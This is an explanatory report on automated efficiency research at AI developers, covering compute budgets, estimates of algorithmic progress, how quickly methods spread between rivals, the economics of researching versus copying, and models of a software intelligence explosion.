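# Automated efficiency research at rival AI companies: who does it, how fast the gains spread, and what parallel effort does to progress

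## Efficiency research and its automation

Efficiency research in AI is the search for methods that reach the same performance with less computing, or better performance with the same computing. Its main users are companies that run clusters, which are thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) wired together to train or run models. A handful of companies now buy or lease clusters costing billions of dollars. Some of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are also developers, meaning they train their own general-purpose AI models. Developers have begun to hand parts of efficiency research to AI systems. The research counts as automated when AI agents do a large share of the coding, the experiments or the choice of ideas.

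Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and estimates that the company's five biggest supply deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. At that level of spending, a method that did the same work with a tenth fewer chip-hours would free capacity worth around $10 billion a year at Anthropic alone.

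### What the chips do

A developer's cluster has three main uses. Experiments test ideas, usually on a model much smaller than the one the company plans to sell. A final training run produces the model the company releases. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for users.

The split between research and serving varies by company and year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, against $1.8 billion on serving. The estimate is rough because it relies on figures OpenAI showed investors, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware puts serving at no more than 27% of Anthropic's computing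 bill, and training, research and internal use at 66% or more.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. These estimates are highly uncertain, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, but final runs account for a minority of spending across companies whose research budgets differ by a factor of up to 35. A method that makes experiments cheaper therefore reduces a larger expense than one that speeds up only the final run. Because companies find new methods through experiments, the savings also pay for more searching.

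### Where the savings come from

Some gains come from low-level chip code. An accelerator does arithmetic much faster than it fetches numbers from its main memory, so badly arranged code leaves the arithmetic units idle. FlashAttention is the standard example of a fix. It changes how a language model computes attention, the step that weighs each piece of a text against the others. Older code wrote the whole table of weights to main memory and read it back. FlashAttention gets the same result faster by working through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip itself.

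Better scheduling reduces the time chips sit idle. Denain and Wu note that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of waits between runs, failed jobs and debugging. If the chips a company uses for experiments do useful work half the time, a scheduler that raises this to 60% by filling the gaps with queued jobs lets the company run a fifth more experiments on the same chips.

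Better architectures and training recipes change the calculation itself. The largest known case is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer needs 10 to 50 times less computing at large scale. Training recipes have also improved. For about two years, developers followed a rule that made their models too big for the amount of text they trained on. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the corrected "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 cut the computing needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the day.

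Developers also remove repetitive or low-quality text from the training set, or add textbook-quality text, so that the model learns as much from substantially less data.

Faster chip code and better scheduling let the same chips finish a training run sooner, without reducing the number of arithmetic operations in it. The published estimates of progress are based on operation counts, so they miss these gains, and a large buyer's savings could be bigger than the estimates suggest.

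### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, due to better methods and data rather than better chips. Developers improve their methods and enlarge their clusters at the same time, so researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly and have to separate the effects of the two.

The older estimate starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as it grows:

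L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error on unseen text, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D the amount of training data, and E the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let N and D count for more each year, as if better methods made a model of the same size act like a bigger one, and fitted the result to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

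Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went at it differently. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, then assumed that capability C depends on training operations F as

C = k log F + b

where k is how much capability extra computing buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k they looked at families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at several sizes, so that only computing differed. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. So the computing needed fell sixfold a year, which is the same as halving every four and a half months or so.

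The difference between the estimates of 2.8 and six doesn't establish that progress has accelerated sharply. The sixfold estimate has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because estimates of k differ across the three Llama families, and 2.8 is well within that range. The two estimates also cover different things. The older one counts only pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. The newer one uses test scores, which also reflect what developers do to a model afterwards, such as training it to reason step by step.

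*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives reason to doubt both estimates' assumption that progress is steady and equal for small and large models. In its experiments, all the innovations tested added up to a gain of only 7.9 times for very small models. At 2023 computing levels, the switch from LSTMs to transformers made up 72% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the Chinchilla correction made up most of the rest. These results suggest that a yearly rate is an average over a few large jumps and many small steps, and that whoever trains the biggest models benefits most from the jumps.

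The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It looked at the model that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. A LessWrong commenter objected that a few models drive the result, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute, which makes later models that match them look very efficient. That seems right as a criticism of 60 as a general rate of progress, but the number is still informative for a company trying to catch up with a leader that uses compute inefficiently.

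Developers also have private measures of progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the company's main one, the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. The measure tracks pre-training progress on a fixed scale, but it combines the effects of better methods and bigger clusters, so it doesn't show how fast either is advancing.

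### A method that everyone can use at once

Economists call methods non-rival because many companies can use the same one at once, whereas a chip that one company is using is unavailable to others. Once somebody has worked out a better way to arrange the memory traffic in attention, every cluster in the world can run the improved code on the same day, and the code works as well for the discoverer as it did before.

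Finding a method costs the same whether ten thousand chips will run it or a million, so companies with the biggest clusters have the most to gain from each discovery. A rival that learns the method gets the saving without paying for the search, which is called a spillover. Many companies can use the same method at once, but the company that finds it can keep it secret, and developers now publish far less than they did. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023.

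In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model what happens when an efficiency gain reaches everyone. They treat performance as a function of money spent, where hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys and methods determine how much performance those operations produce. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more companies can afford it, which they call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, including for the company that was already ahead, which they call the performance effect.

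Suppose company A has 100 units of computing power and company B has 10. A new capability needs 300 units with today's methods, so neither company can reach it. Suppose also that methods improve sixfold a year, both companies can use every improvement immediately, and neither buys more chips.

| | Units the capability needs | What A's 100 units could do, in today's units | What B's 10 units could do, in today's units |
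|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 300 | 100 | 10 |
| After one year | 50 | 600 | 60 |
| After two years | 8.3 | 3,600 | 360 |

Through the access effect, A gets the capability after about 7 months and B after about 23. But by the time B gets it, A can train a model that needs ten times as much computing, so the tenfold ratio between them is unchanged. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a tenfold advantage in computing equals about 0.39 points, roughly two thirds of the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

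The lag between A reaching a result and B matching it depends on the speed of progress. It is about 15 months at sixfold progress a year, and would be 27 months at the older rate of 2.8-fold. Faster shared progress shortens the lag even though the leader's advantage in computing stays the same.

The example assumes a lot. A's advantage grows from tenfold to sixtyfold if only A has the new methods in the first year, and shrinks to less than twofold if only B has them. Pilz and colleagues also point out that performance can hit a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and in a task like that the leader has little room to improve while everyone else catches up.

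### From writing code to choosing experiments

Automation of this research comes in degrees. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder, roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Applied to efficiency research, it looks something like this:

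1. Engineering. A researcher asks for a faster version of some chip code, and the AI writes it, tests it and reports the speed.
2. Running experiments. The researcher has an idea, say a new rule for pruning data. The AI sets up the runs, gathers the results and analyses them.
3. Ideas. The AI proposes what to test next and works out what the last result means.
4. Strategy. The AI decides which lines of research to pursue and orchestrates whole research campaigns.

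*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the highest level of automation as teams of artificial researchers carrying out every stage. As early evidence for the higher levels, it cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. As of November 2026, though, the evaluation group METR had concluded from Anthropic's internal data that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

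Chip code is close to ideal for automated efficiency research, because an agent can tell within minutes whether a new version is better by timing it and comparing outputs. A new architecture is much harder to judge. If its advantage appears only in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the biggest past gains, an agent that tests on small models to save compute may discard its best idea.

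The participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed about where automation will lead. In one view, AI takes over more and more of the work and each improvement speeds up the next, until progress either explodes or runs into diminishing returns. In another, the tasks that AI cannot do set the pace. If AI did four fifths of the work instantly, the whole would go at most five times faster. In a third view, researchers continually find new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people stay central even while progress is fast. The agents also run on the same accelerators that the experiments need.

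If companies A and B both have such agents, the simple example becomes uncertain in three ways. Will B and every other large buyer use AI to search for new methods themselves, or wait for others to find them? How long will it take before a method that A discovers is running on B's cluster? And if both companies search at once, will they find new methods sooner, or use scarce computing power to find the same thing twice?

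## The case that every large buyer automates and gains spread quickly

One view is that every large buyer will run its own automated search for efficiency gains, because the savings are huge and AI agents can do much of the work, and that each company's discoveries will be running on its rivals' chips within months. These two predictions are in tension, because the faster discoveries spread, the less reason any company has to pay for making them. Whether both can be true depends on how much money is involved.

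### What a saving is worth

In an illustrative case, a $50 million research programme finds a method that cuts a company's annual cluster bill by 5%. A company that spends $10 billion a year on its cluster would save $500 million a year, ten times the cost of the programme. A company that spends $200 million a year would save only $10 million, so it would lose $40 million on the programme in the first year. If a better method replaces this one after a year, the programme would save more than it cost only for companies that spend over $1 billion a year on their clusters.

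The biggest buyers are far above that threshold. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon will together spend $610 billion on capital expenditures in 2026. Not all of that will go to AI clusters, but even a tenth of the average per company would be about $15 billion.

A 5% saving is small compared with the pace of the field. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, the computing needed for a given result falls by 5% about every ten days, and at the older 2.8-fold rate about every 18 days. But a 5% saving is large compared with what one AI discovery has saved across a whole company. AI Tech Connect's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google agent that searches for better algorithms, recovered about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing through better scheduling. On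 a $10 billion cluster, that would be worth $70 million a year, which covers the $50 million programme, but not by much. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention 32.5% faster and one piece of the training code for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but each of these is only part of what a cluster runs.

### Why not wait?

A company could also let its rivals pay for the research, which economists call free-riding. If rivals' results would arrive in four months anyway, the company's own programme is worth only four months of the saving, or about $167 million. Leaving aside the cost of copying, research beats waiting when

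s × C × L > R

where s is the share of the bill that the method saves, C the yearly cost of the cluster, L the time in years until a rival's result arrives, and R the cost of the programme. With a lag of four months, the threshold rises from $1 billion a year to $3 billion. The company with the $10 billion cluster should still do the research, and would do better to wait only if the lag fell below about five weeks. With a saving of 0.7%, however, four months are worth just $23 million, and even this company should wait.

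Some companies can buy the result instead. Suppose that copying a rival's method costs $2 million in engineering and tests, and that a seller offers the method today for 40% of the first year's saving. The net gain over that year, in millions of dollars, is then:

| | $10 billion cluster | $200 million cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Do the research | 450 | −40 |
| Wait four months and copy | 331 | 4.7 |
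| Buy now | 300 | 6 |
| Wait one month and copy, if results spread that fast | 456 | 7.2 |

With a four-month lag, the large company does research and the small one buys. Both would rather wait if the lag were only one month, but if every company waited there would be nothing to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) raises the problem that spillovers strong enough to spare followers the cost of experiments would also discourage the leading companies from doing research, and associates it with the economist Kenneth Arrow. So the view holds only if gains spread quickly but still slowly enough that research is worthwhile, which for the largest buyers means a lag of about a few months.

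However quickly rivals match its other gains, a company still has a reason to search for savings that no rival will find. Code tuned to one company's mix of chips and models, for example, may be of little use to anyone else. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, lists such firm-specific improvements among the gains that may not reach the rest of the industry. These improvements support the claim that every large buyer will automate, but count against the claim that gains spread.

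Buying can also mean giving up model development altogether. Brookings notes that Apple, which could afford to build its own leading model, chose to rely on Google's.

### Research staff for rent

A company that wanted its own efficiency research once had to hire a large team of expensive specialists. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. Now a company can rent agents to do part of the work, and OpenAI's own usage gives a rough idea of the cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In total, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*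 (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

At these prices, twenty researchers who each used $7,000 of agents every working day would cost about $42 million a year, so the $50 million programme could be quite a small group. Two researchers at the median level of use would cost about $1 million. If they and their agents could find the 5% saving, doing the research would save more money than waiting on any cluster costing more than $60 million a year, even with a four-month lag. That leaves out the cost of experiments, and it's far from certain that two people could find the saving, but cheap agents could make it worthwhile for the smaller buyer in the example to do its own research instead of remaining a customer.

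Some evidence suggests that companies outside AI development can automate efficiency research. Google opened AlphaEvolve to every customer of its cloud service in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes how it works. The customer supplies a working program and an evaluator, a script that tests and scores any new version. AlphaEvolve proposes changes, the customer's machines run and score them, and AlphaEvolve uses the scores to propose better ones. The payments company Klarna reported that in three weeks AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs and doubled the throughput of one of the company's largest training pipelines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used it to tune GPU code on its Frontier supercomputer and called the work an "encouraging first step", without giving a speed-up figure.

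Google chose these testimonials, so customers who got nothing from AlphaEvolve are unlikely to appear among them. Klarna's pipeline also probably had more inefficiency to remove than the code at a leading developer, where specialists have been removing it for years. Still, Klarna is a payments company, and it got a large efficiency gain without building a research lab.

General-purpose agents are less dependable. In the OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reports, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. That failure rate counts against this view, because making inference cheaper is a central part of efficiency research. OpenAI also found that people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. So a buyer can rent most of the labour but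 still needs some people who can tell when an agent has gone wrong.

### Knowing that it can be done

Followers know that a solution exists, which the first discoverer did not. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. After one developer makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put far more effort into it. They may not know how the leader did it, but they no longer risk spending a year on something impossible.

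In biology, for example, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at a 2020 assessment of programs that predict the shapes of proteins. It was far more accurate than any other program, but DeepMind didn't publish the full method until July 2021. In the meantime, an academic group led from the University of Washington built its own version, RoseTTAFold. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes how the group started from five features that DeepMind had outlined in its presentation, such as using attention to relate distant parts of a protein. The group tried many combinations of these features, first building a network that handled the protein's sequence and the distances between its parts together, then adding a third track for its 3D coordinates.

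RoseTTAFold came out on the same day as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper, and Epoch AI counts it as a near-reproduction within seven months. Epoch AI reads RoseTTAFold's score off a chart as 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. It also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute. Baek and colleagues suggest that limited hardware may explain part of the gap, because their chips didn't have enough memory to train on large proteins whole.

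This is good evidence that an outline can be enough to reproduce most of a result. It is weaker evidence that just knowing a result is possible helps others reproduce it, because DeepMind had described the main design choices. The group was also unusually well placed to use them, having built the second-best method at the same assessment.

The second case is closer to the business of large buyers. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish the training method. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes an academic attempt to reproduce o1 that began on the day of the release. By December, *o1-Coder* (2024) listed six similar releases by companies. One was an early version of DeepSeek's R1, which *Reasoning Revealed* judged comparable to o1-preview. The timeline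 in Kellogg (2025), *What's R1 & Everything Else?*, dates the full R1, which matched o1, to 20 January 2025, just over four months after the preview.

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains how it got there. The researchers began with a model that DeepSeek had already trained to predict text, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward r, mainly for a correct final answer, and the training method compared it with the rest of the group:

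A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, A is about 1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but its accuracy on a hard mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

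This training method was itself an efficiency gain. The usual alternative needs a second model, typically about as big as the first, to estimate how well an attempt is going, and DeepSeek's method does without it. OpenAI's secrecy had delayed followers by months. DeepSeek published its method and released the trained models for anyone to download, which cut the delay to days. By Kellogg's timeline, a Hong Kong university had replicated DeepSeek's results five days later.

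The o1 case is less impressive than the dates suggest because some of the imitators had help from o1 itself. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) found that training on tens of thousands of o1's answers was enough to beat o1-preview on the same mathematics exam, but warned that this approach limits a model to roughly the level of the model it copies. DeepSeek acknowledges that web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them deliberately.

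The other problem is that the measured lag depends on the starting date. OpenAI had an early form of the technique, known as Q*, by November 2023. R1 came four months after the preview of o1 but 14 months after November 2023. Imitation was quick once rivals could see o1, but in the example the discoverer's savings depend on the longer period. Epoch AI has also heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, the best-equipped rivals can close such a gap faster than the public releases show.

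### How much technique is secret?

Gains would spread even faster if companies had few secrets. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that they don't have "that much secret sauce". He points to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models aren't far behind those of the leading companies, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. If the leaders also had much better methods, the gap ought to be wider. Outsiders can also learn a good deal about how modern training works from open-weight models, and news spreads between the leading companies through gossip.

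Shlegeris guesses that the information someone gets from working inside a leading company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and he says the median answer from staff he has asked is similar. His guess is about information useful for making AI safe, not methods that save compute, so it can't be used as the value of L in the formula. But it is consistent with most technical news spreading within about three months.

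The speed at which new developers catch up also suggests that gains spread quickly. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, wrote that many Chinese companies took only six months to roughly match the best open models, and that some had started building general-purpose models only after DeepSeek's success. They could hardly have done so unless most of what they needed to know was available. However, they caught up with open models, whose developers publish much of their method.

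Shlegeris acknowledges exceptions. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data before DeepMind published it, and OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. These are among the most valuable discoveries of the period, so the biggest discoveries may stay secret for a while even if ordinary techniques leak. The Chinchilla case still partly supports the view that gains spread quickly, since at least three leading developers had the rule before the public did. Shlegeris also concedes that open-weight developers probably trained their models on stronger models' outputs, which makes their methods look better than they are. He expects the leading company to become more secretive if AI speeds up its research and it pulls ahead.

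### What could stop it

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* assumes that efficiency gains benefit every developer, and describes this as a simplification. If leaders keep some gains private, the small-budget developers it considers catch up more slowly, but they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. The view in this section also requires gains to spread quickly, because a gain that takes five years to spread is of little use to a company deciding what to do this year.

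Copying also takes work. Epoch AI notes that a follower who understood a rival's new method on the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai have plenty to copy, but they still have to pay for experiments. Outside AI, Epoch AI cites an estimate that when other companies in the same field of technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2–3%. Spillovers of that size are substantial, but they don't replace a company's own research. However, a buyer that has to experiment in order to copy already has much of what it needs to search for new methods itself.

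The weakest part of this case is the assumption that large buyers can rent AI agents to do research, because the companies that sell the best agents compete with some of their customers. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, records that Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to train competing AI models and that OpenAI forbids the use of its models' output to develop rival ones. Read literally, OpenAI's rule would cover faster training code that one of its agents wrote for a rival developer.

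It isn't clear how much such rules matter in practice. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) observes that users regularly break the rules and questions whether suppliers could enforce them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compares five suppliers' rules and finds that some are considerably stricter than others.

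But a supplier can cut off a customer's access without winning in court. AI Hackers reports that in June 2025 Anthropic cut nearly all the capacity it sold directly to the coding-tool maker Windsurf, with less than a week's notice, and that in August it revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. A supplier can also keep its best research model for itself and rent out a weaker one.

OpenAI could fall back on its own models, and a company like Klarna is no threat to Anthropic or Google. The buyer most at risk has a very large cluster and wants to compete in AI, but doesn't yet have a model good enough to do its research. It could use open-weight agents, which no supplier can withdraw once they are downloaded, but it would then be searching with weaker tools than the companies it was trying to catch.

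## The case that the companies with the most compute pull ahead

A company that searches for efficiency gains with weaker tools and fewer chips than its rivals may fall further behind with every round of research. People who argue that gains won't spread quickly expect this to happen to every developer except the few with the biggest clusters. They expect those few to find more methods, get more out of each one, keep their best research models for themselves, and use the gains to speed up the next round. Those developers also start far ahead. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

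### More experiments, and bigger ones

Companies A and B from the earlier example have 100 and 10 units of computing power. If each uses half of it for experiments, and testing an idea takes 5 units for a month, A can test ten ideas a month and B can test one. If a test takes 20 units for a month, A can still run two at a time, but B would have to stop everything else and use all its computing power for two months to run one.

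The size of an experiment matters because small tests can mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also miss ideas that work at large scale. Training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important for models the size of GPT-4.

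Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If A's methods improve sixfold in a year, B's would improve about threefold with a tenth of A's compute. If neither learned anything from the other, A's effective compute advantage would grow from tenfold to about twentyfold after one year and fortyfold after two. These are guesses by people who have never had to work with so little compute, and they also suggest that researchers who lost nine tenths of their chips would find ways to economise.

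The historical record fits the argument. Epoch AI points out that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had more compute than nearly anyone else, though it concedes that some of these ideas may not have needed much compute. The same companies can also hire the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Since rich companies can buy both chips and talent, we can't tell from this record how much each contributed.

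### Methods that save more at larger scale

If company A has 100 units of compute and company B has 10, a method that is equally useful at every scale leaves A ten times ahead. But if a new method triples efficiency at B's scale and multiplies it by six at A's, B's 10 units do the work of 30 and A's 100 do the work of 600. A is then twenty times ahead, even if both companies learned the method on the same day.

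The best evidence that some methods save more at larger scales comes from the comparison of transformers and LSTMs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A small transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower level, which takes more compute. Extending the trend gives a saving of about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and, even with an early transformer recipe, 352 times at 2023 budgets. By contrast, the paper treats the saving from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, as about twofold at any scale.

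The invented method above is close to the paper's trend. As training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the saving relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, so it slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

Companies with the most compute can pull ahead even when methods are public, because some methods help more at larger scale. Google published the transformer in 2017, and anyone could use it, but the companies that went on to train the biggest models got the most from it. Small tests can miss such methods, which makes large experiments more valuable.

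The numbers are uncertain, though. The largest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI says an earlier version of the paper extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute. The paper says LSTMs might have scaled better if researchers had tuned them as carefully as transformers. Better data may also explain much of the recent progress, since models improved over the year before Epoch AI's essay without much growth in training compute. The experiments didn't test whether better data saves more compute at larger scale. The two big scale-dependent gains the paper identifies, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, date from 2017 and 2022. They show that a discovery can favour the companies with the most compute, but future discoveries may not do so.

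### Keeping the best model at home

A developer can use a new model for its own research before anyone else has it, and Toner and colleagues report that this often happens. One employee of a leading developer told their workshop that he had used internal AI tools to build around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

Suppose A's new model makes research one and a half times as fast. If A keeps the model to itself for four months and then sells it, it does six months' worth of research in that time and gains a two-month head start. If A never sells the model, the head start grows by another month every two months, until B builds or buys something as good.

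*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from leading developers, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether developers would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for instance that it would vary by company.

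In 12 interviews, researchers said that one reason to keep a model back is that selling it would speed up competitors. In ten interviews, they mentioned the shortage of chips, because a chip that serves customers can't do research at the same time. One participant thought $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. In six interviews, they raised the risk that others would misuse a released model or copy it, including by distillation (training another model on its outputs).

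Money was also the most common argument for release, raised in ten interviews. A startup founder said developers have to raise about $20 billion more every year and need to show investors growing revenue to get it. That seems a serious obstacle to complete secrecy, since a developer that sells nothing will struggle to pay for the cluster that gives it its lead. But it could sell a weaker version and keep the full model to itself, as some participants suggested, which would bring in revenue while preserving its head start.

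The sample is small and not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, choosing many of them because they had worked on related topics and finding others through recommendations. The interviews do show that in 2025 people close to the work thought withholding was a likely business decision.

### When gains feed the next round

So far A's advantage adds up over time. It would compound if better AI sped up A's research, which would then improve its AI further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, examines this feedback loop, assuming that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

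The paper illustrates the loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company can run its AI twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months, and if the third doubling takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling comes sooner than the last.

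The parameter r summarises this. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when the AI improves in some other way that helps research as much. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is 1, the next doubling needs twice the effort, the workforce has also doubled, and the time stays the same. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, the difficulty wins.

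To see what this does to a small head start, suppose that A and B have equal numbers of chips, that A automates its research one month before B, and that the first doubling takes six months. Neither learns from the other. A's software is then better than B's by the following amounts:

| Months since A began | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| 12 | 6% | 12% | 25% |
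| 18 | 4% | 12% | 97% |
| 20 | 4% | 12% | 840% |

In all three cases, B reaches every level exactly one month after A. The size of the gap depends on how much progress A makes in that month. At r = 2 the model predicts infinite progress soon after month 20, which is impossible, so the last row mostly shows how abruptly a month's delay can become decisive before progress hits some limit.

Having more chips matters more than starting early. If A could run ten times as many AI researchers as B from the same date, even at r = 0.5 its software would be nearly eight times as good as B's after 18 months, and it would still have ten times the chips to run it on. So the companies with the most chips can pull ahead without any explosion.

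### How uncertain r is

Nobody has observed fully automated research, so researchers estimate r from human research. They count how many times efficiency doubled while the number of researchers doubled once. For image recognition, the estimate is about 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also cite 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Their best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, which they reduce to 0.5 to 2 for a company whose supply of chips has stopped growing.

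The later Forethought paper, by Davidson and Houlden, starts from the image-recognition figure and adjusts it step by step:

| Consideration | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pre-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger clusters on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
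| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They put the range at 0.4 to 3.6, and the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. Several of the adjustments could each change the answer. Without the doubling in the second row, for example, the result would be about 0.6. Forethought calls the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill divide r by three to account for the lack of extra experiment compute, whereas Davidson and Houlden reduce it by only a quarter. Ho and Whitfill assume that chips contribute to research in proportion to their share of its cost, which they put at about two thirds. If AI multiplies the labour while the chips stay fixed, only the other third of the input grows. This correction brings all their estimates of r below 1. Much of the disagreement is therefore about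 how far AI labour can replace experiments.

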